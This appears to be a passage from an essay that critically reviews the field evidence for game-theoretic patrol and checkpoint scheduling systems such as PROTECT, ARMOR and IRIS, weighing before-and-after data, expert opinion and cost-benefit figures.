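The same research group compared its software with human planners in a large security exercise. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports that 80 officers in 23 teams patrolled ten stations during the eight-hour exercise. The officers followed a schedule written by police planners in the first session and a game-based schedule in the second. Each session had three hours of patrols and an hour of debriefing, and total patrol time was the same in both.

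Observers at each station rated every half hour how far they agreed with 12 statements about security there. They did not know which schedule the officers were following. The game-based schedule had higher average ratings on every statement but one, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. The exception was a statement about whether the schedule had stopped officers from completing an action, which the observers found hard to judge without seeing the schedule.

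The two schedules differed in ways largely unrelated to randomness. The planners gave every station the same 45 minutes and let teams choose which level of the station to patrol, so several teams sometimes ended up on the same level. The software assigned teams to particular levels and sent the most capable ones to the most important stations. It also saved the planners a day of work. Software with no model of an attacker might provide many of these practical advantages.

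The exercise could not test unpredictability because officers used only one schedule drawn from the game-based policy. The order of the sessions may also have affected the results, since the officers had practised on the same stations before they followed the game-based schedule.

The group also tested patrols against ordinary crime. Two teams of two officers patrolled 14 stations for two hours on each of two days, making two arrests and writing five citations. The test did not compare the patrols with another schedule, so it showed that officers could follow them but not that the patrols reduced crime.

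### PROTECT at the port of Boston

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a program called PROTECT in Boston to schedule boat patrols around important sites. According to An and Tambe, PROTECT differed from earlier systems because it planned for a quantal response attacker, who usually but not always chooses the better targets. Its evaluation compared real patrols before and after the Coast Guard adopted it, and also used a team of mock attackers.

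Before the U.S. Coast Guard introduced PROTECT, its patrols had a clear weekly pattern, with few visits on one day and a peak on another. The most valuable areas did not consistently get the most visits. Afterward, the quiet day disappeared and boats visited the most valuable areas more often throughout the week. The Coast Guard likewise reports that the program eliminated the old patterns and led to more patrols at important sites.

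This is good evidence that the patrols became less predictable, at least to someone looking for a weekly pattern. But any sensible random schedule would have removed the quiet day. To show that the game itself helped, the Coast Guard would have had to compare PROTECT with a simpler method, such as a lottery that gave important sites more tickets.

The mock attackers were a Coast Guard team that tried to see the port as an al-Qaeda-linked terrorist would. They judged that the patrols deterred attacks better after the change than before. This is expert opinion, since no real attacker reported being deterred.

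Boat crews also began reporting illicit activity in the port, where none had been documented before. The number of boats and crews had not increased, so extra resources can't explain the change. But the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, which may have led them to notice or report more. The evaluation did not separate the effect of the guidance from that of the schedule.

### The evidence for ARMOR

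Taylor and colleagues list seven vehicle stops in January 2009 that found firearms at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. One car contained 16 handguns, four rifles, another pistol and an assault rifle. The stops led to five arrests. The researchers call the figures encouraging but not conclusive, but also write that potential attackers seem "to be caught at a high rate".

The list doesn't support that second claim. Nobody knows how many cars with guns passed the checkpoints, so no rate can be calculated. Many people who carry guns to airports have no plan to attack anyone, and three of the seven stops ended without an arrest. A comparison with firearms found before ARMOR would be more useful, but the researchers could not access the arrest statistics it required.

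Even a before-and-after comparison would have been hard to interpret. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in the same place all day and followed a fixed sequence of locations. Afterwards, they ran several and moved them during the day. Part of this change came from a larger security budget, so any improvement couldn't be attributed entirely to ARMOR. Still, the new checkpoints were clearly harder to predict than a repeating sequence, which is probably the best-supported benefit.

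Experts who knew the airport thought well of ARMOR. The head of the airport police said it made travellers safer, and his deputy told a congressional hearing that it had helped improve security over the previous 18 months. A team of Israeli transport security specialists concluded it was a key part of the airport's defences. These experts would probably have noticed an obvious flaw, but they could not tell how many attacks ARMOR had prevented, and the police had an interest in defending a system they had chosen.

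Taylor and colleagues also tested how much the schedule depends on the experts' payoff estimates by multiplying all of the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. The test is limited because it scaled every loss by the same factor and left the attacker's payoffs unchanged. An error about which road terrorists most want to use could matter much more.

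Even well-scheduled inspectors may not be worth their cost. The US air marshals, whose flights the IRIS program schedules, cost about $1.2 billion a year. Stewart and Mueller calculate that this spending pays off only if more than two attacks like those of 11 September 2001 would succeed each year without the marshals. By contrast, barriers that protect the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year and would pay off if they faced one such attack every 200 years. Better scheduling could make the marshals somewhat more effective, but only an enormous improvement would close that gap.

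### Are the systems still in use?

There is little public information about the current status of these systems. An and Tambe reported in 2012 that ARMOR and IRIS were in use, that PROTECT was running in Boston and New York, and that the TSA was testing GUARDS at one undisclosed airport. The U.S. Coast Guard's web page describes Boston as still using PROTECT, with further tests in New York and Los Angeles–Long Beach, but a 2012 copy of the page has the same wording, so it is not evidence of use in 2025 or 2026.

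The TSA was evaluating a threat screening game by 2018, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it ever adopted game-based passenger screening. Security agencies have reasons to keep such details secret, so the lack of confirmation doesn't prove that the TSA rejected the method.

Tuccille (2025) cited a Los Angeles Daily News report that the city's Metro had largely stopped trying to enforce fares years earlier, and that almost half of passengers were riding free. The 2013 trial therefore seems unlikely to have led to lasting game-based fare inspections.

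The officers in that trial had caught about 16% of the passengers they checked. The rise to almost half fits the idea that passengers respond to inspections, although the two figures were measured differently and much else changed between them, including travel during the pandemic. If enforcement did largely stop, we can explain the rise without a subtle model of surveillance, because passengers only had to notice the lack of checks.
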